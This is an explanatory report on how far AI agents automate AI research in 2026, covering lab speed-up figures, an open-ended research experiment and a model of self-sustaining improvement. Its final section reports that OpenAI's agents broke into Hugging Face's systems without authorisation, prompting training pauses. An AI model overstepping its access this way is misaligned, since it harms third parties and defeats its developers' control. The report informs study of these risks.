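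A researcher's output can also rise more than the whole laboratory's pace, because all the researchers share the same chips and wait for the same training runs. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Claude takes part in over 90% of the work, but by the formula, the speed-up would be less than twofold if less than half of the work had become instantaneous.

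OpenAI measures progress mainly by what its agents can do. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure counts all running time, including time when an agent achieves nothing.

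OpenAI's agents succeeded more often between January and July, as judged by another AI system. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. Researchers also ran more experiments, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more computing power than in 2025.

### Research with a clear goal

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic can't necessarily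 train its real models 52 times as fast.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents looked for ways in which a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of running time in total and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In later tests on preventing unwanted behaviour in models, Anthropic found that an agent closed 85% of a similar gap, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers.

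Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments, which it picked because one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models seem more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is doing well.

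### Research without a clear goal

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no program could score. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it normally handles.

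Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its reasoning and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed a bug in the harness and later asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the engineering of the research itself. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

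The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with their results. Both began with reasonable ideas that resembled the original researchers' early approaches. The agent studying personas planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, mostly on artificially altered datasets, and when none worked, it argued that no method of that kind could. One of the original researchers called this a huge leap from a few unsuccessful attempts.

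Each agent could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself. Over 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward, much as they now use the results of a program's tests. That would extend reinforcement learning to questions that now lack a checkable answer. But both papers in this experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

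Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw similar failures. This makes it less likely that the failures were due to one model or harness, although the new agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. They didn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

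Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Bias could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low, and both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit. The original researchers had spent months on their work, so the experiment is better evidence that these agents couldn't do such research in six days than that they could never do it.

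How much this slows the loop depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on the kind of research they tested.

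### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An agent that speeds up research doesn't necessarily start a self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for one as a product of three terms:

r × e × c > 1

The model works in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half as much training computation.

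- r is the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- e is how much research effort effectively rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For c, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

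At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4%. The loop more than doubles the original improvement but then dies out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining now but could become so in the near future, because the 9% appears to be rising.

They acknowledge that the calculation is very rough. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research effort were still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than they assume, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Laboratories could narrow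 the range by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and agents.

The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computation, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. As with partial automation, the unchanged part limits the gain, so training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the unchanged part, which agents may be less able to improve.

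Even a sustained acceleration might be limited to work that a program can check, such as making training code more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow capabilities from broader ones, because only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research. A fast feedback loop therefore wouldn't by itself make the resulting models more general.

The time each round takes sets another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't grow without bound in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years, but if every round took at least a month, at most 24 would fit. For now, long training runs and slow experiments set a minimum time per round, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

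Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the essay also calls for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Amodei's claim is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, since a feedback loop can exist and grow stronger without yet sustaining itself.

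The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's post reports rising success on the tasks its researchers give agents, so whether agents are improving at research may depend on which tasks one counts. The straight-line rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index fits Naam's view, but agents may still have contributed by making up for improvements getting harder to find.

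### Pauses in training

Unauthorised actions by agents also slowed the loop in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. Anthropic halted some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

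Restricting one model slows research less than it might seem, because a laboratory can use the chips for other work. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing to other models.
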